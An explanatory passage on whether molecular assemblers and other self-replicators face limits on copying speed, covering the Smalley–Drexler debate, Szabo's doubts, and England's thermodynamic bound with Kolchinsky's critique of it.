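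In 1989, researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms on a metal surface. This showed that a machine could put individual atoms in chosen places, but nobody has built an assembler that can make another assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that none could work as described, because the atoms in an assembler's arm would get in the way and stick to the atoms it was moving. Drexler replied that enzymes already build molecules precisely without such arms. Enzymes prove that molecular machines are possible, but they work in water and make a limited range of materials.

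In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo doubts that a general-purpose replicator could be fast. He argues that bacteria rely on other organisms for food and that lichens, perhaps the simplest self-sufficient replicators, grow slowly. He suspects a basic trade-off between speed and generality. Some cyanobacteria are a partial counterexample, since they live on light, air, water and a few salts and can double in a couple of hours. Szabo also points out that a replicator built from diamond-like parts has far fewer possible designs than a living cell, and perhaps none of them works. Calculating assembly speed can't resolve that objection, because the 1,000-second figure applies only if a working design exists.

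Drexler later shifted his emphasis to "atomically precise manufacturing". Fourmilab's review of his later book describes a factory that starts with simple chemicals and assembles small parts into larger ones. Such a factory could be useful without any free-floating replicators. Its doubling time would depend on how quickly it could make another factory, along with the power supply and the feedstock, and nobody has a tested design from which to calculate that.

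### Heat and the speed of copying

One result in physics can look like a universal speed limit on replication. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, calculated the least heat that something must release when it copies itself. In its simplest form, the result is

entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g/δ)

where g is the rate of copying, δ is the rate at which copies turn back into their original ingredients, and entropy is in units of Boltzmann's constant. England estimated that *E. coli* releases less than three times the minimum heat when it divides.

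Some writers read this in reverse, as a limit on growth. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) concludes that a replicator's growth rate depends on the heat it releases, its durability and its internal entropy. England himself encouraged this reading by arguing that a replicator made of DNA could not grow as fast as a similar one made of RNA, because DNA is so durable that the reaction would not supply enough energy.

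Even taken at face value, the formula would barely limit how fast a bacterium could divide. Because it contains a logarithm, dividing twice as fast would raise England's minimum heat for *E. coli* by only about 2%.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, rejects reading England's formula as a limit on growth. Suppose a molecule X helps turn an ingredient A into another X. The reverse reaction needs two copies of X to meet, so its rate rises with the square of their number. Each copy could also turn back into A on its own, at a constant rate. But if most copies disappeared that way, thermodynamics would require most new ones to form without help from existing copies, and X would no longer be copying itself. England's formula needs both copying and its reversal to happen at a constant rate per copy, which Kolchinsky shows is impossible.

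Real organisms die and leave waste instead of turning back into their food. Dying is a separate process, with no fixed connection to how fast they reproduce. *E. coli* cells die about once in 2,000 generations. With that death rate as δ, England's formula requires at least 7.6 units of entropy per copy, less than the cell produces by using one molecule of its fuel, ATP. The cell actually produces about 330 billion units per copy.
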